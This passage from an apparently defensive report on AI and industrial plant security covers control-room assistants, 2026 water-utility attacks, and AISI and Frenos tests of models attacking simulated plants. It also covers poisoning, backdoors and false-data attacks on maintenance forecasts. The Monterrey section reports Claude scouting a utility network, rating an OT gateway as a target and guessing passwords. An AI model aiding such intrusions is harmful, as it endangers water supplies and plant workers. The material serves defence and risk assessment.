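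If the AI runs in a remote data centre and the link fails, its last command may stay in force, so the PLC should switch to the old controller when a new command is, for example, two minutes late. CISA and its partners advise owners to add new failure states like a lost link, and the steps for bypassing the AI, to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures.

The Darmstadt system shows why one fallback threshold may not be enough. The AI chose the operating mode and temperature settings, while the PLC kept control of pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank fell below 45°C or rose above 85°C in production mode, the PLC restored the old rules. But the target at the top of the tank was 70°C, so the AI could deliver water too cool for production without triggering the fallback. An owner should add a tighter limit for poor performance, such as a supply temperature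 more than 3°C below target for an hour.

In Darmstadt, the AI resumed control as soon as the temperature was back in range. This suits a research trial that has to keep collecting data. In a working plant, the AI could repeatedly push the process out of range, hand over to the old controller and then regain control. After a second fallback in one day, the old controller should keep control until an engineer has found the cause.

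### Language models and agents in the control room

CISA and its partners advise against using LLMs for safety decisions because the models may fabricate plausible but false information. They also explain that developers usually build in randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A pressure trip has to respond the same way every time, within a known number of seconds. Turning off the randomness would make the answers more repeatable, but the model would then repeat any false answer too.

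Supervised use is easier to justify. An assistant can find the right page in a manual, summarise the night's alarms or draft a handover note. ENEOS Materials' production-technology director, Masataka Masutani, calls the retirement of experienced staff a serious challenge for the industry, and searchable records could preserve some of what they know. An assistant might have helped the G-REDL engineers by showing them the correct page of the maintenance manual, but it could have misled them if it had invented a shorter procedure. The assistant should therefore display the original page, and operators should work from that page instead of the summary.

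A plant can test an assistant with its own documents. Suppose engineers collect 300 questions from past shifts, including 50 that the manuals do not answer. The correct response to those 50 is that the manuals do not contain the answer. Two engineers grade the answers separately and mark any that could lead to injury. They also ask each question several times. If the assistant is right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it answers the same question correctly five times in a row only about 90 per cent of the time.

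Even if the assistant gives no dangerous answers in 300 test questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1 per cent. If operators ask 40 questions a day, that rate would mean a dangerous answer every two and a half days on average. This may be acceptable when someone checks each answer against the manual, but it is too high to let the assistant decide whether to shut down the reactor.

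An AI agent can carry out actions as well as answer questions. An agent that changes the tank's set point, rather than only reading the historian as an assistant would, is a controller and needs the same six stages of approval, the same guard and the same independent trip. An agent that takes 20 seconds to reply could propose an hourly filling schedule, but it is too slow to replace the PID loop that moves the valve. Agents also read text from many sources, some of which may contain malicious instructions.

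Human approval helps only if the operator can check the proposal. If the agent proposes raising the tank's level from 2.5 to 3.4 metres, the screen should show both values, the limit and how long the tank would take to reach that limit if the outlet blocked. The agent's explanation isn't evidence that the proposal is safe, because a language model can write an equally convincing one for a bad proposal. The guard should check approved commands too, in case the operator makes a mistake. CISA and its partners add that logs should record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines.

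Using a language model to write PLC code is easier to assure than letting one run the process. The finished program is fixed, so engineers can review it line by line and test it with hardware in the loop like any other program. A supplier's update to the language model doesn't change code already in the PLC, but it may change how a live agent behaves, so the plant has to test the agent again before restoring its write access.

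## Ranking the risks by what has happened in plants

As of October 2026, most documented harm to industrial plants has come from people who broke into ordinary controllers, and in most of these cases nobody has shown that the attackers used AI. An assessor could spend months on a predictor's error rate while a programmable logic controller in the same plant accepts commands from anyone on the internet.

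AI adds three risks. A plant's own AI can fail by itself, for example when a predictor misses a worn bearing. An intruder can attack that AI, perhaps by altering the readings it receives. An attacker can also use AI against a controller that contains none. The assessor should rank these risks by how often each has happened, how much damage it did and how good the evidence is. Attacks that involve no AI are the baseline.

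### What the incident counts include

Cyberattacks with physical effects are still rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* gives a total of 57 worldwide in 2025. That number is small even though it comes from a vendor with an interest in the subject, Waterfall Security Solutions. The company's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) is partly addressed to security teams seeking funding.

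Other published figures count targets, or only scanning. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports CISA's figure for July 2026, the first from a federal agency on that month's attacks. *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) gives a figure that Minnesota's IT agency provided to The Hacker News. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports the remaining figures, which come from two security companies, Kaspersky and Cato Networks.

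| Who counted | Period | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 2025, worldwide | 57 | Cyberattacks with physical consequences |
| Kaspersky | April to June 2026 | About 40 | Attacks on industrial organisations, of which only a handful reached machinery |
| CISA | July 2026, United States | More than 100 | Water-sector systems exposed to the internet that attackers targeted |
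| Minnesota | 26–27 July 2026 | More than 30 | Water systems affected, with an unknown number disrupted |
| Cato Networks | September to November 2025 | 14,426 | Internet addresses that received automated requests, mostly to read industrial data |

These numbers are not comparable, because a targeted controller may have kept working and a request to read data usually changes nothing. Any comparison of 2025 with 2026 also depends on whether the Minnesota campaign counts as one attack or as more than 30.

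An average can also mislead, because the attackers went after systems with exposed controllers. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so 100 targets in a month is fewer than 1 in 1,000. If 2,000 systems had an exposed controller (an invented figure), 5 per cent of those would have been targets that month, and the direct risk to the rest would have been close to zero.

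Each of these counts starts from an attack, so none covers AI that failed by itself. AI incident databases have a different gap, because their entries can depend on news coverage. For example, OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in one such database, bases its classification of the event on a news article. Journalists write about hacked utilities but rarely hear about a predictor that missed a failing bearing. How often such failures happen is therefore unknown, as is how often a plant's AI is attacked.

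Even attacks often go unrecognised. Companies mislabel OT incidents as IT incidents, according to research by the industrial-security company Dragos described in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. SANS, discussing the same research, writes that in many cases "no one knew what they were looking at". Dragos has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells monitoring that would identify such incidents, but the problem is plausible in plants that keep few records of what their controllers do.

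Under-reporting can reverse a ranking. Suppose, using invented rates, that owners report half of the attacks that stop a plant but only 1 in 50 of the stoppages caused by model errors. If a database held 57 attacks and three model errors, the true totals would be 114 attacks and 150 model errors. A short list of AI failures is therefore weak evidence that AI rarely fails. An owner can improve the plant's own records by writing down, after every breakdown, what the model had forecast.

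### The water attacks of July 2026

One Monday morning in July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while a local tank supplied them. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

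Braham was one of more than 30 Minnesota water systems that attackers hit on 26 and 27 July, according to the state. In Plymouth, staff lost cellular communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and ran them by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* dates the Braham outage to 13 July, which conflicts with the other accounts. If that date is right, a warning in the following two weeks could have helped other utilities.

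The attackers used simple methods. They looked for PLCs that anyone could reach from the internet, often through a cellular modem, and many of these had a weak password or none. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that the attackers then changed each PLC's IP address, which other computers use to find it, and set a new password. The operators' screens lost their connection to the PLC, and staff could not log in to restore it.

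Operators lost readings from PLCs that only monitored equipment, but a pump could stop if a PLC controlled it. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell residents to boil their water even if nobody has found contamination.

The boil-water notices came from outside Minnesota. Clayton County, Georgia, issued a brief one after a pumping station failed at night. FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack* reports that the state health department knew of no city that had asked residents to change their use of drinking water, although Braham had temporarily asked them to use less. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, adds that officials reported no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

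A large or well-run utility could be exposed without knowing it. CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed cellular modems that may not appear in a utility's records or in routine scans. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims. If one contractor installs the same weak connection for 20 towns, an attacker who learns to exploit it in one town can use the same method in the others.

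At least one organisation told the FBI that it had found altered PLC programs at several sites. This may be more serious than a lockout, because operators notice a lockout almost immediately but may not notice a changed program. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how altered logic could hide an unsafe level of a treatment chemical, though nobody has confirmed that this happened in the reported cases.

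### Who attacked the water systems

The US government had not officially named an attacker when McLaughlin published her report on 12 August. Minnesota called the attacks coordinated because they shared timing, access methods and type of target, but its investigators could not yet tell whether one group was responsible for them all.

Suspicion fell on Iran, which was at war with the United States. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Tenable, a security company, found the methods consistent with those of CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies connect with the Guard. The similarity in methods is weak evidence, because anyone can try a default password. Neither Iran nor its known hacking groups claimed responsibility.

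Four days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies expanded a warning about Iranian-affiliated groups that were targeting PLCs from Rockwell Automation, Siemens and Schneider Electric. The groups had copied and changed controller programs, falsified what operators saw on their screens, and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. State and federal officials had not publicly connected that campaign with the Minnesota attacks.

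Knowing who carried out an attack helps predict the next one, since a government at war may return better prepared than a vandal would. It matters less for the immediate repair, because either attacker can get into an exposed PLC that has no password.

The FBI and EPA do not mention AI in their notice on the July attacks, and the methods did not require it. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, cites experts who think AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need without fundamentally changing how they break in. She also mentions a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown, so that case is of little help in ranking the risks.

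### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI against this widely used family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The advisory is the strongest official evidence that attackers use AI against ordinary PLCs. The July water attacks that the FBI investigated involved Rockwell controllers, so the two warnings should be kept separate.

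The agencies call the threat active, but an active threat is different from confirmed damage.

| What the agencies write | How they present it |
|---|---|
| Attackers search for poorly protected Siemens controllers on the internet | As observed |
| Attackers use AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools | As observed |
| Attackers read and write data in controllers | As observed, with an uncertain purpose |
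| Attackers are preparing to disrupt plants | As likely |
| Intrusions lead to injuries, damaged equipment or lost production | As possible |

The third row deserves attention because writing to a controller's memory, unlike reading it for reconnaissance, can change how a machine behaves. The agencies think the attackers may be testing their tools or preparing for a later attack, but do not report any resulting physical damage to a plant.

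They also write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working tools, but they don't measure the reduction. The claim is reasonable, since the scripts rely on public information and existing software. But the attackers still depended on exposed controllers, old software and weak passwords, so a plant that has fixed those weaknesses has closed the openings the advisory describes.

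The list of targets includes Siemens' F-series controllers, which carry out safety functions.

### Triton and the loss of a safety layer

In 2017, attackers broke into a refinery outside the United States and installed malware, known as Triton, on safety controllers made by Schneider Electric, according to an indictment that the US Justice Department unsealed in 2022. They designed it to let the plant run in an unsafe state while appearing normal. Instead it caused faults, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The plant lost production but had no accident.

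Staff had reportedly left the controllers' key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. Nine years later, the FBI and EPA advised water utilities to keep such switches in the "run" position except during an approved change.

Triton involved no AI, but it shows why an owner can't treat an attack as another random failure. In the overpressure case, the operator, the automatic trip and the relief valve remain after the cooling pump stops. If they fail independently, the chance that the vessel bursts is

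0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. An intruder who stops the pump and disables the trip raises it to 1 in 1,000. If the intruder also falsifies the operator's screen, so that the operator does nothing, only the relief valve is left and the chance is 1 in 100. This is 200 times the original figure, although no component has become less reliable.

The 2026 campaign against PLCs included both falsified screens and disabled shutdown logic, so an attack that combines them is realistic. The relief valve has no software to attack, which is a good reason to keep it when a supplier offers a digital replacement.

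### Why process knowledge matters

Attackers often find it easier to get into a controller than to know what to do with it. In one rare case, an intruder at an Israeli food producer knew enough to destroy equipment, according to Help Net Security's account of a Kaspersky report on the second quarter of 2026.

The plant used carbon dioxide as a refrigerant. The intruder set valves so that liquid carbon dioxide reached the compressors, which are built to compress gas. Liquid barely compresses, so it can break them. The compressors were a total loss, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacements did not match the originals. Profero, which handled the response, attributed the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state. There is no mention of AI use in the account of the attack.

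By contrast, a program called ZionSiphon did nothing to the Israeli water plants it was meant to sabotage. Its author had finished the part that spread through USB drives, but an error in its target check made the program delete itself. Even without that error, the function meant to raise chlorine levels would only have added text to a file. Darktrace, the security company that analysed the program, thinks a working version could have caused real damage.

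Fast16, malware whose main parts date from 2005, shows what attackers with deep knowledge of their target can do. It corrupted the results of engineering simulations without interfering with physical equipment. It acted only in certain calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, and the engineers saw no sign of a problem. This is probably the closest historical parallel to an attack on a plant's AI, because the attackers falsified a calculation and relied on people to trust the result. But Fast16 targeted ordinary simulation software, so it does not show that anyone has done the same to an AI predictor or controller.

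The contrast between the compressors and ZionSiphon suggests that the need for expertise has limited physical damage. This inference rests on very few cases, and luck, deterrence and good protection have presumably also helped. Still, the right question to ask about AI is whether a model can supply the engineering knowledge that an attacker lacks.

### Monterrey, where AI found the path

An intruder who broke into the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026 got part of that knowledge from AI. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them for *AI in the Breach*. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the attacker's own tools.

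The attacker compromised the utility's office network in January and used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to industrial systems. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology (OT), but Claude rated the server as an important target and researched the vendor's documentation. It then made lists of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker entered the OT network.

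Accounts differ slightly on how much the model did alone. Dragos writes that Claude independently identified and investigated the server. Help Net Security adds that the attacker then instructed the model to attack it, which would mean that a person decided to pursue the target.

AI clearly saved time. Claude found the industrial connection within hours and wrote a 17,000-line program to run inside the network, improving it as parts failed. Another tool, for controlling the compromised computers, went from a basic version to a finished one in two days. But the techniques were already public, and Dragos concludes that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

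OpenAI's models had a smaller role. OpenAI confirms in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* that the attacker used one of them to analyse and summarise stolen material, and says it banned the accounts. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

Dragos, which sells monitoring, argues that prevention alone will become less effective and that plants need more monitoring. The advice may be sound, but in Monterrey an ordinary preventive measure, a password the attacker could not guess, kept the attacker out. The attack also ended too early to settle the question about engineering knowledge. Finding the industrial gateway was a useful step, but the attacker never had to work out which pump or valve to misuse.

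### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Tests can cover the steps that the Monterrey attacker never reached. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, on which a complete attack takes seven steps. Tests on this network are better evidence than a vendor's demonstration because AISI does not sell protection against such attacks.

The models improved quickly. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps on the industrial network, and the best run completed three. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT. According to The Decoder, both Mythos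 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck on the office-IT steps that came before the control system.

By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all seven steps of the attack on the industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, as Help Net Security reports in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10. The industrial result shows that the model could complete the attack, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

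The simulation is easier than a real attack because its networks are small, as CyberScoop notes, and nobody was defending them. A real operator might see an unexpected command and disconnect the controller. Real plants also differ in their equipment, chemistry and wiring, so success against one simulated plant cannot show how well a model would perform against another.

An attacker can also get better results by paying for more computation. AISI found that letting a model process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no extra technical skill from the user. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and reports that two later models exceeded that trend. An owner should therefore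 treat the May result as a minimum for what the best current models can do.

### The Frenos test of ten models

A newer study found higher success rates, but its evidence is weaker. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to assemble the steps of an attack. On 21 October, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) published the results, which include 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

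Three models succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 per cent.

Frenos did not name the models, so other researchers cannot repeat the comparison and a plant owner cannot tell which products to worry about. The low scores are also hard to interpret because a model may have lacked the skill or refused to help, and a refusal protects a plant only until someone finds a way around it.

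Above all, the models wrote plans and did not carry them out. Suppose a plan is sound 90 per cent of the time and has seven steps, each of which works 80 per cent of the time in practice. The whole attack then succeeds in

0.9 × 0.8⁷ = 0.19,

or 19 per cent of attempts. The real figure could be lower if defenders respond, or higher if the attacker can retry failed steps. Frenos' co-founder adds that the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and that better tools could have improved the models' scores. The study is a reason to expect more competent attempts, but it doesn't show how many would damage a plant.

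### The order of the risks

Attacks on ordinary controllers come first because they have repeatedly caused physical effects. The other three places depend partly on judgement.

| Rank | Risk | What has happened | Worst confirmed result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks on ordinary controllers, with no confirmed use of AI | Repeated attacks, including the July 2026 water campaign | Destroyed compressors, lost water pressure, plant shutdowns | Strong on effects, weaker on who was responsible |
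| 2 | Attackers who use AI against ordinary controllers | The Monterrey attempt; reconnaissance of Siemens controllers | Stolen office data; no confirmed physical damage | Good for Monterrey; less public detail on the Siemens campaign |
| 3 | AI that fails by itself | Poor results in some trials; number of harmful failures unknown | Higher costs and a less reliable heat supply in the Darmstadt trial | Weak, with under-reporting likely |
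| 4 | Attacks on a plant's AI | Laboratory attacks on predictors; number in working plants unknown | Not established | Weakest for working plants |

The third risk ranks above the fourth because a model can fail without an attacker. Someone who wants to manipulate a model's predictions usually has to reach its data first, and an intruder with that much access may be able to stop the pump directly. Manipulating the predictions makes more sense when the attacker wants the damage to look like ordinary wear, or when the AI can send commands to the plant.

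An owner should adjust the ranking to fit the site. If a PLC is exposed to the internet, while the AI only gives advice and inspections continue, the PLC is the urgent problem. If no controller is reachable from outside but managers have cancelled inspections because they trust the forecast, the model's errors may be the larger risk.

The reactor gives a sense of scale. With the automatic trip in place, the vessel bursts about 0.000005 times a year. If cancelling the bearing replacements doubles the rate of pump failures, that adds another 0.000005. An attack that stops the pump, disables the trip and falsifies the operator's screen has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting the vessel. Such an attack would add just as much risk if it happened once in 2,000 years:

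0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 a year.

Nobody can measure a rate that low, and a war or a cheaper attack tool could change it within months. The owner can still act on the comparison, because removing the intruder's route to the trip lowers the risk whatever the true rate is.

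## Protecting the data, models and connections of industrial AI

An intruder can make a maintenance model fail by changing the readings it receives, the records it learns from or the orders based on its forecasts. The evidence for such attacks comes from laboratories, so an owner should start with defences that also catch ordinary faults.

### From the sensor to the work order

The forecast for the reactor's cooling pump is based on a vibration reading and leads to a work order. An attacker has something to gain at each step between the reading and the work order.

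| Point | What an attacker could change | What an attacker could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor | The signal or its calibration | The condition of one bearing | A second, independent measurement |
| PLC or vibration monitor | The constant that converts the signal to a reading; the alarm limit | How the pump's control works | Passwords, a locked key switch, comparison with an approved copy of the program |
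| Historian | Past readings and their times | Production patterns across the site | Separate accounts for reading and writing |
| Repair records | Whether a bearing failed or was merely replaced | Which machines are weak | Comparison with workshop reports |
| Cloud service | The model file or its forecasts | The model and the data of every connected site | One-way export, signed models, vendor terms |
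| Work-order system | The priority, date or part number | When the pump will be out of service | Approval by a named person |

Intruders have already gained the access described in the second row. Those who locked water utilities out of exposed PLCs in July 2026 could change the controllers' settings.

Encryption protects a reading on its way to the cloud, but it cannot correct a false value that the PLC has already recorded. The owner therefore also has to check the reading against the machine.

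CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place helps an attacker plan more precise damage. Years of records for 2,000 pumps, held by one service, would show an attacker which pumps are worn. The agencies prefer that plants export only the features or summaries a model needs. For each pump, this could mean sending an hourly vibration value under a code number, while the plant keeps the list that links codes to machines.

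### A reading that is 20 per cent low

Suppose vibration at the pump's bearing is 4.5 millimetres a second and rises by 0.1 each week. The alarm limit is 7.1, so a correct sensor raises the alarm in week

(7.1 − 4.5) ÷ 0.1 = 26.

Someone then changes the conversion constant in the PLC so that every reading is 20 per cent low. The alarm now comes only when the true vibration reaches 7.1 ÷ 0.8 = 8.875, which happens at

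(8.875 − 4.5) ÷ 0.1 = 43.75,

or about week 44. If this bearing seizes at 8 millimetres a second, it fails in week 35 without a warning.

A loose or badly calibrated sensor can have the same effect, so one check serves both safety and security. A fitter who measures the bearing by hand in week 4 gets 4.9 while the screen shows 3.9, and can see that something is wrong without knowing the cause.

A sudden error also shows in the record, because the reading falls from 4.5 to 3.6 overnight and wear does not reverse. A gradual error is harder to see. If it grows by one percentage point a week for 20 weeks, the reading never falls, yet the alarm still comes in week 44. If the fitter measures every four weeks and the plant investigates any difference above 10 per cent, the fitter finds the error in week 12, which is 14 weeks before the alarm was due.

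Two sensors rarely go wrong by the same amount in the same week, but an intruder who controls the PLC can lower both readings together. The second measurement should therefore bypass that PLC. An intruder could also restore the true values on days when the fitter is due, so some checks should fall on random dates. Staff should save the PLC's program and logs before correcting a wrong constant, because the correction may erase evidence of tampering.

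### False data injection on engine forecasts

False data injection means altering sensor values so that a model or an operator draws the wrong conclusion. Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, tested it on forecasts of remaining useful life for NASA's simulated turbofan engines. They assumed the attacker had connected a device to the aircraft's internal data network and could alter 3 of the 21 sensors.

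The attack began after 130 cycles of about one flight hour each, around the time wear usually sets in. It lasted either 20 cycles or until the end of the engine's life. The table gives the root mean square error, in cycles, for random changes on 37 engines. The recurrent network carries a memory from one reading to the next.

| Network | No attack | Altered for 20 cycles | Altered to the end of life |
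|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 7.5 | 46.9 | 139.2 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 5.4 | 19.3 | 43.8 |

Even a short attack had a lasting effect, because each forecast uses a long stretch of past readings. In one engine, 20 cycles of false data disturbed the forecast for more than 45 cycles.

The attack kept the altered values within each sensor's permitted range but applied no other physical limits. It changed readings by only 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. Many industrial sensors have larger calibration errors, so a network that reacts this strongly would be unreliable even without an attacker. An owner can test for this weakness by adding ordinary sensor error to old records and measuring how much the forecasts change.

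The false data made the forecast of one engine's remaining life jump to around 200 cycles, although its true remaining life was falling below 100. An engine's remaining life cannot increase without a repair, so a simple check on the forecast could have caught the jump.

### Changes designed for a particular model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a particular model gives a wrong answer. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) gave the attacker full access to the model and its data. The attacker could change the readings of all 14 sensors whose output varied, each by up to 0.3 on a normalised scale.

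Without an attack, three networks had errors of 5.8 to 7.9 cycles on 37 engines. The weaker of two attack methods roughly tripled those errors, and the stronger one raised them to about 32 to 39 cycles.

Keeping the model secret may not help much. Examples designed to attack the convolutional network raised the GRU's error from 5.8 to 24.1, even though the attacker did not use the GRU's internal settings. But both networks had learned from the same data, so an outsider without a plant's training data might attack it less effectively.

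Mode and Hoque altered sensor readings in ways that often stay within the sensors' normal range, but they did not require the readings to be consistent with one another. Temperatures and pressures in a real engine move together, so a consistency check might reject some of the altered readings.

Newer work builds physical knowledge into the forecasting model. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) describes an attack on two such models, using data from one bearing in the public PRONOSTIA collection. The models' uncertainty bands stayed bounded as the attack grew stronger, which is a useful sign of stability. However, a narrow band around a wrong forecast would mislead a planner more than a wide band would.

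### Checking the forecast against the physics of wear

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), the most detailed recent test, puts the physical check outside the model. An unrepaired machine should lose one cycle of remaining life with every cycle it runs, so the program adjusts each of the last 30 accepted forecasts for the cycles run since it was made and compares the new forecast with them. If the difference is too large, the program sends the case to a person.

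The same rule works on the pump. In week 9 the reading is 5.4 and rising by 0.1 a week, so the alarm limit is 17 weeks away. If the readings suddenly become 20 per cent low in week 10, the reading drops to 4.4 and the limit appears to be 27 weeks away, a gain of ten weeks that is impossible unless someone has replaced the bearing.

Arunkumar and colleagues attacked a forecasting model for the simulated turbofan engines by applying one fixed pattern of small changes to the sensor data. They limited the size of the changes but did not require them to follow the physics of an engine. The pattern moved forecasts by 65 cycles on average, almost always towards an earlier failure. The table shows how often a healthy engine appeared to need immediate maintenance.

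| Defence | Fixed attack | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Detector of unusual sensor data | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Training the model on attacked data | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Check against earlier forecasts | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector looked perfect until the attacker took it into account, so an owner should ask suppliers for results like those in the last column.

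That column covers an attacker who gets one attempt against an untampered history. A patient attacker can move the forecast a little each time, and each accepted forecast becomes part of the reference for the next. In that test, 64 per cent of healthy cases still ended in a false alarm. Resetting the reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, reduced this to 48 per cent, but inspections every 50 cycles were no better than the original method. The same remedy applies to the pump's gradual error, by comparing the forecast with the last hand-held measurement as well as with last week's forecast.

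On this model, the attacker could cause false alarms much more easily than hide failures. They could typically lower a forecast by 67 cycles but raise it by only 9. Mode and colleagues saw forecasts jump upwards instead, so an owner should test whether an attacker can push each model's forecasts in either direction.

The evidence from real equipment is thinner. Arunkumar and colleagues also used data from an air compressor on the Porto metro, but the data included only two failures. Their check cut the share of cases vulnerable to a false alarm to 10.4 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent when the forecast had a fixed range. The share of failing cases that an attacker could hide fell less, from 50 to 18 per cent.

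The check also takes up staff time. It sent 2.7 per cent of normal turbofan cases to a person. At the same rate, daily forecasts for 2,000 pumps would produce 54 cases a day, or 27 hours of work at the half hour per case that the researchers assume. Many would be repeats from the day before, but the owner would probably still have to limit the check to pumps whose failure could injure someone. An attacker can also overload staff. When the researchers designed an attack to trigger the check, 96 per cent of cases went to a person.

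### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) distinguishes label flipping, which gives training examples the wrong answer, from a backdoor, which teaches the model to respond wrongly whenever a chosen pattern appears.

Where failures are rare, an intruder can do serious damage by changing only a few training labels, an attack known as label flipping. Suppose a training set covers 2,000 pumps for a month and contains 20 failures. Changing five of them to "replaced on schedule" alters 0.25 per cent of the records but removes a quarter of the failures. A clerk can make the same changes by mistake, so the owner should compare a sample of the records with what the workshop found in the removed bearings.

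A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger pattern appears in its input, so the usual accuracy test can miss the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists three possible results: the model treats a fault as normal, raises a false alarm or attributes a fault to the wrong component. The paper also explains that such an attack on industrial equipment has to obey the laws of physics, which limits the patterns an attacker can use.

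*TimeGuard* (2026) reviews attacks on forecasting models and notes that some require only the ability to change the training data, while others require control of the whole training process. An intruder in the plant's historian would be able to change the data. A dishonest employee of the supplier might control the whole process, and the owner's data controls would not stop that person.

Plants that retrain a model on fresh readings give an intruder more time to corrupt it. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who can falsify sensor values and knows when retraining happens. The detector learns only from data that raise no alarm, so the attacker has to change the false values gradually. The attacker still trained the detector to accept particular false readings, such as a wrong water level, without much effect on its normal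 operation.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports the opposite for ten attacks on SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research. Large false values made poisoning impossible, and even with smaller ones the detectors could not learn to accept a significant anomaly without also raising false alarms on normal data. The two findings are compatible if an attacker can teach a detector to accept small errors but not large ones. Even a small error could matter for the pump, because an error of 20 per cent was enough to hide a failing bearing.

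Researchers still rely heavily on the same test plant, SWaT. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares how eleven detectors perform on SWaT when trained on contaminated data. Results from one plant do not establish how detectors would behave elsewhere, and these detectors are designed to detect attacks rather than mechanical faults such as worn bearings.

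Forecasts of remaining life have had less attention. Several companies can train an engine model together by sharing updates to the model instead of their data. According to *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), earlier studies of this arrangement did not consider a participant who deliberately sabotages the model. An owner who joins such a scheme should ask how the operator would detect sabotage.

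### What each defence stops

No single defence covers the whole path from sensor to work order. Each can be tested without putting the reactor at risk.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost | Safe test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data export | Entry to the plant through the export link | False readings sent outwards | A separate route for updates and support | Try to send data back through a spare unit |
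| Network zones | Movement from an office computer to a PLC | An intruder already in the PLC's zone | Mapping and maintaining every connection | Try forbidden connections on a copy of the network |
| Independent sensor | A false reading from one sensor or controller | Errors that both measurements share | Equipment, calibration and fitters' time | Give one sensor a false signal on a test bench |
| Physical consistency check | Values that contradict the machine's behaviour | Slow or well-coordinated changes | Time spent on false alarms | Replay old records with altered values |
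| Signed model | A model file that someone changed or replaced | A bad model that the supplier signed | Protecting keys and managing updates | Alter a copy and try to load it on a test computer |
| Vendor terms | Undisclosed connections and uses of data | A breach that the vendor has not noticed | Negotiation, and possibly a higher price | Run the product on a bench with the internet blocked |
| Disable switch | Further influence from a compromised AI | Harm already done | Keeping the older method ready | Switch off forecasts for a few low-risk pumps |

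If an advisory forecast covers a machine that could injure someone, an independent measurement is usually the best first purchase once no controller is exposed to outsiders. It catches sensor faults, calibration errors and false data, whatever model the plant uses.

### Zones and one-way export

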